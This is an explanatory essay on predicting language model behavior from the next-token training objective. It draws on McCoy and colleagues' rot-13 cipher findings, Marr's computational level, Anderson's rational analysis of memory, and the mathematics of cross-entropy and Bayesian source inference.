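# Predicting language model behavior from the next-token training objective

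## What a language model is trained to do, and the method in brief

Teleological analysis means predicting what a system will do well or badly from the problem it was shaped to solve. Biologists and cognitive scientists reason this way about animals and minds, and *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting what comes next in a piece of text. McCoy and colleagues claim that this training affects the model's behavior even on tasks that look nothing like it, such as arithmetic, sorting a list or decoding a cipher, and that someone who understands the training task can predict many of these effects in advance.

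We can apply the same reasoning to birds. Some species bury seeds and come back for them months later, so we might guess that they have good spatial memory without knowing anything about their brains. In tests of spatial memory, Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better than the related scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. McCoy and colleagues, who use this example, warn that explaining traits by their purpose can mislead in biology, and they do not expect the training problem to account for every property of a language model.

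### Tokens and generation

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but other languages are split more finely. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

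In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model continues the text "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one of these at random in proportion to the probabilities. It can pick a random number between 0 and 1, take "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. If the program draws "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer string. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The program repeats these steps until the response is complete. Researchers call this autoregression, because each output becomes part of the next input.

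The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the steps. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a text of *K* tokens,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}).$$

A model that only predicts one token at a time still implies a probability for every sentence, and the method relies heavily on this.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. McCoy and colleagues ran their tests at zero, so each token in a wrong answer was the one the model gave the highest probability at that point, not the result of chance.

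A model trained to predict the next token can answer questions because ordinary text contains many tasks. A model that accurately predicts what follows "17 + 34 =" has learned some arithmetic, and one that accurately predicts what follows "In summary" has learned something about summarizing. The training text also includes web pages full of questions followed by answers, so the model learns that an answer is the probable continuation of a question. A chatbot responds to a user's request, called the prompt, on the same principle.

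### Three stages of training, each with its own objective

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Developers start with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. They then run an enormous amount of text through it, mostly from the Internet. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position the model outputs its probabilities, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model would give a higher probability next time to the token that did come next. The training objective, the quantity that this process minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual token, summed over the whole text. If the text reads "So long and thanks for all", the model above has a loss of 0.82 on the last word. If the last word had been "that" instead, the loss would have been 2.53. This stage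 produces a base model.

The training objective has no term for whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) state formally that next-token prediction can teach a model whatever links between reasoning and answers the training text contains, but does not itself tie the model's output to the right answer.

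Instruction tuning, in the broad sense that includes training on human preferences, starts from the base model. Developers train it further on questions and commands paired with suitable responses (hundreds of thousands of them, according to Jurafsky and Martin) and on people's judgments about which responses they prefer. The first part is still next-token prediction, but on text chosen to show how an assistant should respond. The second part rewards responses that people like. A base model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on what kind of page the text resembles, while an instruction-tuned model answers it.

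Reasoning training is the newest stage. It uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Here, the model is rewarded for reaching a correct answer after writing out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early prominent case, but OpenAI has published only a general description of how it trained the model. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025), written outside the company, infers that o1 depends on maximizing a reward, whereas earlier models mainly minimized prediction errors.

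These differences in objective affect behavior. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tracked sixteen models with openly available parameters, some of them base models and some with later training, step by step through reasoning problems. They tested whether the right answer became more probable as a model became more certain of an answer, right or wrong. This link was unreliable in base models but generally held in models with later training, though it could weaken on problems too hard for the model. In a controlled experiment, the link emerged during the supervised training itself. Predictions based on pretraining alone therefore miss an important influence on behavior.

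McCoy and colleagues start with pretraining because it is much longer than instruction tuning, and they conjecture that it therefore does more to shape the model. This is reasonable but uncertain, because a short stage can change behavior out of proportion to its length, and the conjecture predates the spread of reasoning training.

### A body built for four legs

The central idea is that a system shaped for one problem and then used for another may fail in ways that only the original problem explains. McCoy and colleagues compare this to back pain. The basic mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, with the spine parallel to the ground. Humans began walking on two legs recently, in evolutionary terms, and holding the spine upright strains it and makes lower back pain common. Someone who studied only walking on two legs would find this design puzzling without knowing that the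 spine evolved for walking on four.

Similarly, a user who asks a language model to solve an equation is using a next-token predictor to do it. If the model makes a mistake that no calculator and few people would make, the cause may be the prediction task it was trained on. The 2023 paper adds two other kinds of mismatch. The first comes from a change in environment. A taste for fatty food helped people when such food was scarce but harms them where it is plentiful, and a model's environment also changes when it meets text unlike its training text. The second comes from how a system is built. Humans have a blind spot because of how the optic nerve leaves the retina, and some failures of a neural network may likewise come from its construction.

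The analogy is imperfect because evolution has had little time to rework the spine, whereas developers can train a model further on the task it does badly. That is a reason to treat a predicted weakness as a hypothesis about a particular model at a particular stage of training.

### The shift cipher

McCoy and colleagues explain their method with a shift cipher, and it makes a good running example because it leaves no doubt about the right answer. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 1, *How are you?* becomes *Ipx bsf zpv?*

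A shift of 13 is called rot-13, short for "rotate by 13". To encode "Stay here", we number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, add 13 to each letter's number, and subtract 26 if the result is greater than 26. S is 19, which becomes 32 and then 6, or F. T is 20, which becomes 33 and then 7, or G. A is 1, which becomes 14, or N. The table shows the whole phrase encoded with a shift of 13 and with a shift of 12.

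| Letter | Position | Add 13 | Rot-13 | Add 12 | Rot-12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 19 | 32 → 6 | F | 31 → 5 | E |
| T | 20 | 33 → 7 | G | 32 → 6 | F |
| A | 1 | 14 | N | 13 | M |
| Y | 25 | 38 → 12 | L | 37 → 11 | K |
| H | 8 | 21 | U | 20 | T |
| E | 5 | 18 | R | 17 | Q |
| R | 18 | 31 → 5 | E | 30 → 4 | D |
| E | 5 | 18 | R | 17 | Q |

The message reads "Fgnl urer" in rot-13 and "Efmk tqdq" in rot-12. Decoding it means counting each letter back 13 or 12 places in the alphabet. The task is deterministic, meaning that the input fully determines the correct answer, and one procedure handles all 25 possible shifts. A person who can decode rot-13 can decode rot-12 by changing one number. If either is easier, it should be rot-12, which takes one fewer step per letter.

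*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that rot-13 is over 100 times more common than rot-12 in Internet text. Members of online puzzle forums write hints in rot-13 so that nobody reads a spoiler by accident, and no such custom exists for rot-12. Because 13 is half of 26, applying rot-13 twice restores the original, so one tool both encodes and decodes.

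That figure is a rough estimate. The researchers searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for phrases such as "rot13" and "Caesar cipher", and checked the hits by hand to remove irrelevant ones, such as references to a gene called ROT2. They counted every document that mentions a shift, even if it contains no encoded text. Searching for the encoded words themselves failed because too many of them also occur naturally with other meanings. For example, "stop" shifted back by one letter is "rsno", an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The researchers therefore had to assume that the number of mentions is proportional to the number of encoded examples, and that C4 resembles the private training data of the models they tested. Because the gap is a hundredfold, both assumptions only need to hold approximately.

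One objection to the example is that models process tokens, so a task about letters might be unfair to them. McCoy and colleagues checked this by asking for the spelling of 1,000 single-token words, and GPT-4 got 999 right. Another objection is that rot-13 might be easier to learn because it is symmetric, so every example of encoding is also an example of decoding. The researchers do not address this, but they tested all 25 shifts, including other common ones that lack the symmetry, such as Julius Caesar's shift of 3.

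### The steps of the method

Broken into steps and applied to the cipher, the method runs like this.

1. State the problem. This takes in the training task, the text the model trains on and the kind of network that does the learning, a division that comes from the psychologist John Anderson. For a base model the problem is next-token prediction, over Internet text, with the neural network design called a transformer.
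2. Find the ideal solution. Ask what a perfect solver of that problem would do. A perfect predictor of correctly decoded messages would put all its probability on the one message that fits, whatever the shift, so at this step rot-12 and rot-13 look the same.
3. Add the learner's limits. A real model learns from a finite number of examples, and it has seen few of rot-12. Its estimates there are rough, and where several decodings seem possible, the more ordinary sentence has an advantage.
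4. Derive comparative predictions. Rot-13 should be easier than rot-12. Within rot-13, a message that decodes to an ordinary sentence should be easier than one that decodes to jumbled words.
5. Test them. Give the model both versions under the same conditions and compare. GPT-4 did decode rot-13 far more accurately than rot-12.
6. Revise for later training. Work out what instruction tuning and reasoning training reward, and change the predictions to match. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, concluded from their tests of o1 that a complete analysis has to cover every kind of optimization that developers applied to the system.

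Most testing of language models starts with an ability that people care about, rather than with the training objective. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the SAT, for example. Someone testing rot-13 this way would probably write a few sentences, encode them and count the correct decodings. They would not think to vary how ordinary the sentences are, because rot-13 decoding works the same way on any sentence. The idea of varying this comes from analyzing what the model is trained to do.

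### What form the predictions take

McCoy and colleagues insist that each prediction is only that one task is harder than another for the model, not that the model cannot do the harder task. Showing that a model cannot decode rot-12 would require trying every way of asking, including prompts that draw out a chain of thought, since one success would refute the claim. The claim that rot-12 is harder than rot-13 only requires testing both in the same way, so in most of their experiments they simply asked for the answer.

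A comparison needs a model that gets some answers right and some wrong. McCoy and colleagues tried two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, but dropped them because they scored zero on most tasks. In contrast, o1 scored so high on both versions of several tasks that the researchers had to make the tasks harder and count the tokens it used to reach an answer before they could look for a difference.

The comparative form also makes the predictions easier to defend than a user might like. McCoy and colleagues hold that a gap in any setting supports their predictions, even if the model scores perfectly on both versions of the task in another. That is a fair standard for a claim about what shaped the model, but it leaves open whether the gap appears in the setting a particular user cares about. A model that can write and run a short Python program should do rot-12 as easily as rot-13, and McCoy and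 colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. For someone using that version, the prediction about the bare model is still true but matters only when the model answers without running code.

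## Where the method comes from: Marr's computational level and Anderson's rational analysis

McCoy and colleagues took their teleological approach (*telos* is Greek for "goal") mainly from two cognitive scientists. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in the 1970s that understanding an information-processing system requires working out what problem it solves. John Anderson, who studied memory, turned a similar idea into a procedure for predicting behavior.

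### The cash register

When Marr wrote *Vision* (1982), many researchers in artificial intelligence treated a program that performed a task as a theory of that task. He complained in the book that this often left no way to tell whether a program could handle a particular case except by running it. Users of language models now have much the same problem.

Marr's example of a better explanation is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. He asks why it adds prices instead of, for instance, multiplying them. He starts his answer from what shoppers consider fair.

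1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as buying the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not change the bill.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not change the total.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the shopper having spent nothing.

Each rule matches a property of addition. For example, the second matches the fact that 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3, and the fourth matches the fact that every number has a negative that cancels it. Multiplication fails the first rule, because a price of zero would make the whole bill zero. We therefore know what a fair register must compute without opening it, whether it runs on gears or chips.

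Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong if we take the rules only as algebraic properties. A register that cubed each price, added the cubes and charged the cube root of the result would have all four properties, and it would charge about $1.26 for two $1 items. The third rule excludes this register only if we take it literally, because a shopper who paid for the two items separately would spend $2 in total, but calculating that total already uses ordinary addition. The error doesn't undermine the cash register example, but it shows that a list of requirements can look complete and still allow more than one solution.

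### What each level explains

What is now usually called the computational level describes what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Below it, Marr placed the level of representation and algorithm. A machine that adds needs some way to write numbers down, and the choice affects which procedures are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Adding column by column and carrying works well with Arabic numerals, but multiplication is very awkward with Roman ones. The lowest level is the hardware. A child adding on paper and an electronic cash register may follow the same procedure with entirely different parts.

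The levels are only loosely connected, so an explanation at one level can leave a question at another unanswered. The exact number of levels is not important. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four because he separated an algorithm from the mechanisms that carry it out.

Suppose a cash register gives 75 for 47 + 38. At the computational level, we can say that the answer is wrong. At the algorithmic level, we can say that the register failed to carry the 1, from which we can also predict that it will get 41 + 38 right. To learn why it failed to carry, we have to look at its parts.

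Marr gives similar examples from vision. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of hardware. So is the fact that a mixture of three primary colors can match any color, which is mostly because we have three types of color-sensitive cell. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing fits two equally plausible solid cubes, which is a fact about the problem rather than the brain.

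Errors often reveal the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways when the task becomes too hard. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio replaced their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes after experiments on human perception contradicted it, but they kept their theory of what the matching has to achieve. Likewise, an analysis of next-token prediction may explain why a language model makes one kind of error more often than another without identifying the steps inside the network that produce those errors.

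Marr considered the computational level the most important. In his comparison, a researcher who examines nothing but neurons will no more explain perception than someone who examines nothing but feathers will explain how birds fly. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense only in light of aerodynamics.

Marr's discussion of the housefly comes closest to how McCoy and colleagues reason about language models. Part of the fly's visual system steers it toward small moving objects, with built-in settings suited to chasing another fly a few inches away. If the object is an elephant 100 yards away, the fly fails to intercept it, and sometimes a fly wastes energy chasing a falling leaf. Like human back pain, these mistakes can be explained by the problem the system originally evolved to solve.

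### Anderson's six steps

In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), Anderson called his method rational analysis and applied it to memory, categorization, causal inference and problem solving. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists six steps, much like those applied to the cipher. The researcher specifies the goals of the cognitive system, builds a formal model of the environment it is adapted to, and makes as few assumptions as possible about its computational limits. The researcher then derives the optimal behavior, compares it with experimental results and, if the predictions are wrong, revises and repeats.

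Anderson derived his predictions from the environment and assumed as little as he could about the mind's mechanisms, whereas most psychologists of the time predicted behavior from a model of those mechanisms. He treated optimality as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it predicts, and he did not claim that evolution always produces the best design. Critics dispute the optimality assumption, and a later variant, resource-rational analysis, gives the mind's computational limits a larger role.

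Biologists and psychologists have used similar reasoning. Biologists who explain traits as adaptations ask what a trait is for. Chater and Oaksford, in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (1999), give the example of birds' nests, whose function is to shelter eggs. In psychology, Roger Shepard's law of generalization (1987) applies when an animal has learned that one thing has a certain consequence, such as being edible. The chance that the animal treats a second thing the same way falls roughly exponentially with how different the two seem. Shepard derived this curve from the problem the animal faces, which is to guess which other things have the same consequence.

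The revision step is a weak point because a researcher who may keep adjusting the assumed goal and environment until the predictions come out right can explain almost anything. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made this kind of criticism of Anderson's early work on memory. Anderson and Robert Milson had modeled the environment of memory with mathematics developed for library loans and computer files, and Simon argued that their predictions depended on extra assumptions in that model. Anderson answered the criticism in his next study by measuring the environment.

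### Forgetting and the news

Anderson and Schooler argue in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) that a memory holding a vast number of items cannot keep them all instantly available. The best it can do is make the items most likely to be needed the easiest to retrieve. This is their reply to the common view that human memory is badly designed because it fails so often. If *p* is the probability that we need a memory now, *G* the gain from retrieving it and *C* the cost of considering it, the search should stop once *C* is greater than *pG*. If *G* is 100 times *C*, memories with less than a 1% chance of being needed are not worth considering.

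The human side of the comparison came from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published measurements of how much effort he saved when he relearned lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler found that a power function fitted his data well:

$$P = 47.56\,T^{-0.126},$$

where *P* is the percentage of effort saved and *T* is the delay in hours. The formula gives a saving of about 32% after one day and about 21% after 31 days. In a power function, each doubling of the delay removes the same fraction of what is left, here about 8%. An exponential function, which many psychologists had expected, would remove the same fraction every hour, as in radioactive decay. It fitted the data badly.

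To measure the environment, Anderson and Schooler needed records of when people have to remember things. They used 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, transcripts of speech to children, and Anderson's email from 1985 to 1989. They reasoned that each word in a headline requires the reader to recall what it refers to, each word spoken to a child requires the child to recall its meaning, and each email required Anderson to recall something about the sender. In each source they took windows of 100 days or utterances and asked whether an item that had occurred in the window would occur again in the next day or utterance.

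The word "Reagan", for example, appeared on 52 days in one window of 100. To estimate the chance that such a word would appear on day 101, the researchers pooled all the words that had appeared on 52 days and counted how many appeared the next day. The relation between past and future use was nearly linear. In the headlines, a word's chance of appearing equaled the proportion of past days on which it had appeared. In speech to children and in the mail, the chance was a little lower because new words and senders kept arriving.

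They then grouped items by the time since they last occurred, which gives the equivalent of a forgetting curve for the world instead of the mind. They expressed each chance as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and found that the odds also fell as a power function of the delay.

| Source | Item | Chance of recurring, as a multiple of past frequency | Exponent for time since last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* headlines | Word | 1.0 | 0.73 |
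| Speech to children | Word | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Anderson's mail | Sender | 0.9 | 0.83 |

According to the line fitted to the headlines, a word that appeared yesterday has about a 12% chance of appearing today, and a word that last appeared ten days ago has about a 2.6% chance.

The exponents, however, are about six times Ebbinghaus's 0.126. The odds that a headline word returns fall by about 40% with each doubling of the delay, while his savings fell by 8%. Anderson and Schooler predicted only that the two curves would have the same form, because how likely we are to need a memory is a different quantity from how well we recall it. They show, for example, that a power function in the odds produces a power function in recall time, possibly with a different exponent, if people search their memories from most to least likely to be needed and a few memories have high odds while most have odds near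 zero.

The study therefore matched the shape of forgetting but left its speed undetermined. This is weaker support than matching both would be, and the shape itself is uncertain. According to Radvansky and colleagues (2024), an earlier comparison by Rubin and Wenzel found that the power function was one of four simple functions that best fitted forgetting data. Anderson and Schooler themselves said they had no stake in the power function being exactly right.

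The spacing effect is better evidence because it is a more peculiar pattern. People who study something twice remember it better on a test soon afterward if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler selected items that had occurred exactly twice in a window and found the same pattern in all three of their sources. Soon after the second occurrence, items with closely spaced occurrences were more likely to return, and after a long gap, items with widely spaced occurrences were. This makes sense for news, because a word that appears twice in one week and then not for two months probably belonged to a single event, while a word whose two appearances were a month apart may belong to a subject that keeps coming back.

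No existing theory of memory mechanisms, including Anderson's own, had properly accounted for the effects of practice, delay and spacing together. The researchers believed that memory has its form because of the form of the environment, but they acknowledged that the similarity could be a coincidence. They also knew how people forget before they looked at the headlines, so the study explained known findings rather than predicting new ones.

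Later work has partly filled both gaps. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) reports that words in posts from popular Twitter accounts and in Reddit comments recur in much the same way as in the older sources. The first mathematical models of memory it tested did not predict these patterns well. A new model based on Anderson and Milson's did better, partly because it took account of the span of time over which an item occurs. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?* uses the same kind of data to predict in advance how quickly people will recognize items in an experiment. Omnicuris' *Environmental patterns predict memory performance*, a second-hand summary for doctors, describes a 2026 experiment by Anderson and colleagues that found a high correlation between how fluently people recognized words and how probable those words were in the environment.

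### What changes for a trained network

Anderson could measure the environment, but he had to assume the goal of memory. The goal of most human abilities is disputed. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* that Noam Chomsky took the purpose of language to be structuring thought, while others take it to be communication. Analyses that start from these two purposes would lead to different predictions.

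Marr had the same difficulty with vision. In 1973 he heard a lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington about patients with damage to the parietal lobes. Patients with right parietal damage could recognize a water pail from the side, but when they saw one from above they denied that it could be a pail. Many patients with left parietal damage had lost their language and could not name an object or say what it was for, but they could show that they had grasped its shape, even from unusual angles. Marr needed this evidence to conclude that the main job of vision is to build a description of the shapes and positions of things.

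We can read a language model's goal in its training code. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, give this as the main reason for starting at the computational level. Even when people cannot interpret a network's behavior or internal workings, they understand its training objective because people wrote it. Ku's group includes McCoy and shares his approach, but this point does not depend on their experiments.

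Knowing the objective also leaves researchers fewer ways to explain away a failed prediction in the revision step of Anderson's method. If a prediction about human memory fails, the researcher can decide that memory has some other goal. If a prediction about a base model fails, next-token prediction was still the objective, so the mistake must lie in the assumed environment, the assumed limits or the reasoning. A researcher can still blame a failed prediction on later training, though. Developers also often keep their training text private, so we may know a model's goal exactly but its environment only roughly, whereas Anderson knew the environment better than the goal.

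A training objective is also different from a system's purpose. Hamrick and Mohamed apply Marr's levels to several machine learning systems, including a tool that uses hospital records to predict when patients will get worse. They put the goal of improving patients' outcomes at the computational level. The hospital wants better outcomes, but training can only push the tool toward whatever its designers chose to measure, which may be different. Ku and colleagues instead put the training objective at that level. Their choice is better for predicting behavior, because a purpose that never entered the training could not have shaped the network.

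Confusion about levels can also lead critics and defenders of a system to argue about different things. Hamrick and Mohamed give the example of DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. Critics said that it did not really know what a ball or a paddle was. This could mean that its objective was wrong, because it rewarded points and did not refer to objects, or that its type of neural network was badly suited to representing objects. The remedies differ, and only a new objective would answer the first complaint.

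Ku and colleagues pair methods for studying minds with methods for studying AI systems in a table, level by level. At the computational level, cognitive scientists explain behavior as the best response to the pressures of an environment, while AI researchers reason from the training objective and look for departures from an ideal standard. At the algorithmic level, psychologists infer mental processes from reaction times, errors and judgments of how similar things are, and AI researchers can study a model's errors and similarity judgments too. At the implementation level, neuroscientists record from brain cells and scan brains, while AI researchers examine artificial neurons and the circuits they form, for instance by replacing some of the network's internal values to see how its output changes.

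One of Ku and colleagues' examples of an ideal standard resembles the cash register. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add up to 1, just as the order of the goods must not affect the bill. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers systematically broke rules of this kind, in a pattern similar to people's. Ku and colleagues treat this as a bias that the model shares with humans. The bias also fits the training objective, because people who misjudge probabilities wrote much of the training text, and next-token prediction rewards a model for matching that text whether or not its probabilities are coherent.

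Marr's levels have no obvious place for learning, and Hamrick and Mohamed note that Poggio later proposed adding it as a level of its own. The omission matters little for a cash register, because the engineer who knows it must add also chooses how it adds. The developers of a language model choose the objective, the text and the network design, but not the procedure the model uses to decode a message in rot-13. Training produces that procedure, and the objective determines only what counts as an improvement along the way.

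## What a perfect next-token predictor would do

A base model's objective is simple enough that we can work out exactly what would satisfy it. Anderson's method starts from a system's goal, environment and computational limits. McCoy and colleagues match these to a language model's training task, its training distribution (the kinds of text it trains on and how common each is) and its architecture (the design of the network). The table compares this with Anderson and Schooler's study of memory.

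| Anderson's factor | Human memory | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Retrieve the items most likely to be needed | Predict the next token |
| Environment | Headlines, speech to children, email | Internet text |
| Limits | The cost of considering each memory | What a transformer can compute |

McCoy and colleagues reason that a neural network learns statistics whatever it trains on, and that the task and the text determine which ones. The popularity of rot-13, for example, is a feature of the text. If puzzle forums had settled on rot-12 instead, we would expect from the same analysis that models do worse on rot-13 than on rot-12.

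To find the ideal solution, we ignore the architecture and imagine a learner with unlimited text and computing power. An ideal predictor is a model whose next-token probabilities equal the true ones for its training text.

### Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

At any point in a text, let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that token *x* comes next and *q*(*x*) the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over everything that might come next, the loss on a single token, −ln *q*(*x*), becomes the cross-entropy loss:

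$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x).$$

If we subtract and add the sum of *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*), the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence } D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is at that point. It doesn't contain *q*, so training can't reduce it. For example, "letter" and "book" are both reasonable continuations of "I wrote a", and even an ideal predictor cannot predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities.

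The divergence is never negative. This follows from the fact that ln *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. Putting *t* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) gives

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0,$$

and the two ends are equal only if *q* matches *p* for every token. The loss therefore has a single lowest point, at the true probabilities.

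Suppose only two tokens can come next, with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A model that predicts these probabilities exactly has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 does better when the more likely token comes up but much worse when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.074 + 0.691 = 0.765 nats, and the difference of 0.154 nats between the two losses is the divergence.

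| Predicted probabilities | Average loss (nats) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

Overconfidence can greatly increase the loss, and a model that gives probability 0 to a token that sometimes occurs has an infinite loss. At temperature zero, however, the models in the first, third and last rows would all produce the same token every time, so a user could not tell their answers apart even though their losses differ.

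The training loss weights each context by how often it occurs in the training text, so the same divergence adds less than a hundredth as much to the loss on rot-12 as on rot-13. A perfect predictor has no divergence even in rare contexts, but a nearly perfect one can still make large errors there.

The phrase "true probabilities" relies on an assumption about where the training text comes from. Most long passages occur only once, so we can't count what usually follows them. We have to imagine the training text as a sample from a larger process, roughly everything that people might have written and posted, and take the probabilities from that process. If we used the frequencies in the training text itself, each unique passage would have exactly one continuation with a frequency of 1, and a model that had memorized the whole collection would have the lowest loss. That model would be useless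 on new text, and it isn't what McCoy and colleagues have in mind.

### Guessing where a text comes from

Internet text comes from a great many writers with different subjects, skills and habits, and the next word depends on which of them is writing. The reader of a page sees only the words so far. If *s* stands for a possible source, the rules of probability give

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_s P(x_{n+1} \mid s, x_{1:n})\,P(s \mid x_{1:n}).$$

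Here *x*₁:ₙ is the text so far. The last factor is the posterior probability of the source, meaning its probability given that text. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the source is times how likely the source was to produce the text.

Suppose a collection of pages is 80% recipes and 20% laboratory instructions, and one of its pages begins "Dissolve the salt in 100 ml of". In this collection, 1 in 1,000 recipes and 12 in 1,000 laboratory pages begin this way.

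| Source | Share of pages | Chance of this opening | Product | Posterior | Next word "distilled" | Next word "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Recipes are four times as common as laboratory pages, but the opening makes a laboratory page three times as likely as a recipe. The ideal probability of "distilled" is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.455, and that of "warm" is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.155. The probability of a laboratory page then rises to 0.45/0.455, or 99%, if the next word is "distilled", and falls to 0.03/0.155, or 19%, if it is "warm".

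A predictor that ignored the opening and kept the original 80–20 split would give "distilled" a probability of only 0.136 and "warm" 0.408. If we group all other words as a third outcome, its divergence from the ideal on this one word is about 0.34 nats, more than twice that of the overconfident 0.9 and 0.1 prediction earlier. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the network to bring its probabilities closer to the ideal ones, which requires using the clues to the source.

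The formula is a limited guide to what a model learns. Any correct set of probabilities satisfies it, however the model computes them. A network could in principle give the right answer without containing anything we would recognize as a list of sources and their probabilities. The training objective also doesn't reward a model for separating sources that write identically. If left-handed and right-handed authors produce the same text, telling them apart would not improve the model's predictions.

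### Looking for the source inside small networks

Does a trained network represent these posterior probabilities? Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, derived what a network should represent and then looked for it. As a transformer reads a text, it computes an embedding, a list of numbers from which its final layers produce the next-token probabilities. Those layers have access to the text only through the embedding. If the predictions are perfect, the embedding must therefore contain everything in the text that matters for predicting the next token. Statisticians call a summary with this property a predictive sufficient statistic:

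$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = P(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})),$$

where *s* now stands for the summary.

Coin flips are the simplest case. In one of their datasets, each sequence of flips came from a different coin, and the researchers drew each coin's chance of heads from a distribution with an average of 0.2. After *h* heads in *n* flips, an ideal predictor should give heads a probability of (*h* + 2)/(*n* + 10). After six heads in ten flips, this is 0.4, which is between the average of 0.2 and the observed rate of 0.6 because ten flips are limited evidence about the coin. After 300 heads in 500 flips, it is 0.59. The order of the flips makes no difference, so the predictor needs only *h* and *n*.

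Zhang and colleagues worked out the ideal summary for three kinds of process and trained small three-layer transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings to predict sequences from each. They then trained a probe, a much simpler model, to predict a particular quantity from the embedding. Because a probe that is too powerful could do the inference itself, they usually used a single linear layer.

Coin flips are an exchangeable process, meaning the order of the items does not affect the probability of the sequence. The researchers also used numbers from bell curves with an unknown center and spread, and numbers from exponential distributions, which often describe waiting times. In each case the probe recovered the quantities that an ideal predictor would need. With bell curves, a network might encode the average of a sequence only because the average is its best guess for the next number, so the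 researchers also checked for the spread, which that guess does not require. The probe recovered the spread too. It matched finer details of the posterior less closely until the researchers gave it an additional layer.

The networks do not seem to have simply stored the sequence, although an embedding of 128 numbers has plenty of room for ten values. When the researchers tried to read the first ten values from the embedding at the tenth position, they recovered the tenth perfectly but the other nine only roughly. The networks also still worked when the environment changed. For example, the probe recovered the right quantities from coins that averaged 80% heads instead of 20%.

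Hidden Markov models are closer to ordinary text because the order of tokens matters. The process moves among hidden states, each with its own token probabilities, much as an article might move from background to methods to results without labeling the parts. Zhang and colleagues used four states and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The ideal summary is the probability of each state at the next step, and the probe recovered this with about 91% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing.

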